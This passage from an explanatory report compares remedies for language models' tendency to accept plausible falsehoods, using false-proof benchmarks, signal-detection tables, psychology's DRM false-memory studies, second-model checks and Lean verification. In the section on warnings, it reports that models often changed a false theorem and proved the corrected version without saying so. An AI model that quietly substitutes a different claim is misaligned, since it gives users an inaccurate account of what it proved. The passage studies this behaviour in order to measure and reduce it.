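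The false proofs often depend on a property that holds in a similar case but not in the one at hand. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem in which o3-deep-research tried to prove a false statement. The model's main mistake was the convenient but false assumption that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, as polynomials in one variable do.

The *Beyond Benchmarks* team later built a harder test from 87 altered statements in research abstracts published between February and April 2026. A model passed if it recognised that a statement was false or said it could not prove the statement.

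| Model | Olympiad proofs | Research questions | Passed on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 58% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at olympiad proofs but far worse at rejecting false statements. So a model's skill at proving theorems is a poor guide to whether it will notice a false statement. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

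Both tests used only plausible falsehoods, so they can't show whether implausible ones would have fared worse.

### More suspicion or better evidence

A remedy can reduce acceptance of typical falsehoods by requiring stronger evidence for every claim or by improving the evidence. The rows below compare these approaches using the earlier signal detection example, in which typical claims had a prior of 0.60, surprising claims had a prior of 0.05, and the record was unclear (d′ = 2). In the second row, the criterion is one standard deviation stricter for every claim. In the third, the record is clear (d′ = 4).

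| | Typical falsehoods accepted | Typical truths rejected | Surprising truths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| More suspicion | 4% | 42% | 93% |
| Better evidence | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Suspicion makes a model reject nearly all surprising truths, while better evidence lets it accept most of them. A test that includes only falsehoods can't show this difference, so the two remedies look almost equally good.

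Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but they add no evidence about any particular claim. Psychologists have tried them with DRM word lists. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* describes how researchers tell people that the test will include related words that were never on the lists and ask them not to accept those words.

A warning's effect may depend on its timing. A warning before the list weakens the illusion without removing it. It lets people try to work out the missing word and remember that it was absent. A warning after the list can't change what people have already stored. *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* reports that these later warnings also leave some false memories, and that researchers think the warnings mainly reduce response bias.

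In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, people accepted 81 percent of the lures and 79 percent of the studied words. If a late warning changed only people's criterion for accepting a word, reducing acceptance of the lures to 53 percent would also reduce acceptance of the studied words to 50 percent.

Making the words more distinctive works better. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* (Huff, Bodner and Gretz, 2020), some people solved an anagram for each word instead of just reading it. They recognised more of the real words and accepted fewer lures, so they were better at telling the two apart. A comparable step for a model might be to list the date of every alarm test in a safety file before summarising it, though nobody appears to have tested this comparison directly.

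Warnings can help models a lot, at least on false claims. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check each problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 percentage points. Most of the improvement across models came from answers that corrected the theorem, often without saying so, and then proved the corrected version. This is useful when the user has made a mistake, but it could also lead a model to replace a true but surprising theorem with a more ordinary one. The rate of false proofs doesn't measure that error because it covers only false theorems.

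Several remedies from earlier experiments have a similar problem. The token-probability correction made GPT-4o resist more false documents but also reject more correct ones. The prompts with explicit fallacies lowered acceptance, but the study had no true claims, so it couldn't show whether the prompts would lower acceptance of those too. Activation steering reduced one model's content effect but barely improved its accuracy.

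Training can avoid this trade-off, but the gain in *BrokenMath* was small. After Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of good responses to false theorems, its rate of false proofs fell from 56 to 51 percent. The share of original problems it solved rose from 33 to 38 percent, so the drop in false proofs did not come simply from attempting fewer proofs.

### Longer reasoning and second models

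Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use information it already has. It can help the model accept surprising truths as well as reject typical falsehoods. In the syllogism tests, it made Qwen3-14B accept many more valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In a small pilot, *FormInv* (2026) tested eight models on five false theorems, and the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rejected all five.

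Those theorems were much simpler than the ones in *BrokenMath*, where every model used its maximum reasoning budget and still wrote many false proofs. Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its work lowered its rate of false proofs by 12.5 percentage points, but the rate was still 43 percent. If a document leaves out when a building's alarms were tested, a model can't work out the date by reasoning longer.

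A second model can add knowledge that the first one lacks. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Combining classifiers that read both models' internal states improved detection (last row of the first table). In tests on one model, a larger second model from a different family worked best. The detection scores count correct answers as well as errors, so the improvement didn't come merely from flagging more answers as errors. However, the scores don't show how the combined classifiers handled surprising correct answers.

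Comparing two models' answers can miss errors they share, which is a concern because both have learned from much of the same kind of text. In the *FormInv* pilot, several models accepted the false claim that two sets must be equal if their overlap is the whole of the first set, though the first set could be just part of the second. If models share typical errors more often than odd ones, most of the errors that the comparison misses will be typical. Requiring both models to agree could also reject a surprising but true answer that only one of them gives.

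### Sources and formal checks

Retrieving a source adds evidence from outside the model. In tests by Kim and colleagues, only methods that used external knowledge corrected persistent errors at a rate well above zero, and they corrected only about 20 percent. These methods may not always have supplied the fact the model lacked. Some errors also survive contrary evidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes false answers that models give with high confidence, which are harder to remove than ordinary errors.

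Retrieval can help a model get a surprising fact right, because a good source can outweigh a low prior. It can also introduce a plausible falsehood if the source is wrong, as the experiments with altered documents showed. A retrieved page helps most when there is a reason to trust it other than how normal it sounds.

Formal verification does not depend on how plausible a claim sounds. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) argues that a check on machine-written mathematics must come from a source "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". Lean, a proof assistant, is one such source. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows. A surprising theorem passes as easily as an ordinary one if someone can write the proof. A failed attempt at a proof is not a reason to reject the theorem, because it may still be true.

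Formal proofs can be hard to produce. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* tests, GPT-5.5 wrote them for 17 percent of 41 research statements. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems, and 42 percent of those results came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

Lean checks the formal statement, so someone also has to check that it matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days after the release, nobody had confirmed the match for OpenAI's results. A translator can introduce a more typical reading, for example by writing "positive" where the original allowed zero. A human expert checked the translation of each of the 41 research statements.

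Numerical checks are easier to apply outside mathematics. Recalculating the margin of error would have exposed the impossible statistics that models overlooked in the workplace chat. But a numerical check can miss an error if it tests the wrong cases. *FormInv* also includes the false theorem that x² is greater than 0 for every real number, which fails only at zero. A program that tried a thousand random numbers would almost certainly miss that exception, so it also needs to try unusual cases.

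For the building manager's file, a short program could count the entries in the test log for each month. It would find none between March and September and reject the claim of monthly testing, however routine the wording. If another building's log had an entry for every day, the same program would confirm the surprising claim that staff tested the alarms daily. But a person or model must first decide to check the claim, and may overlook one that sounds routine.
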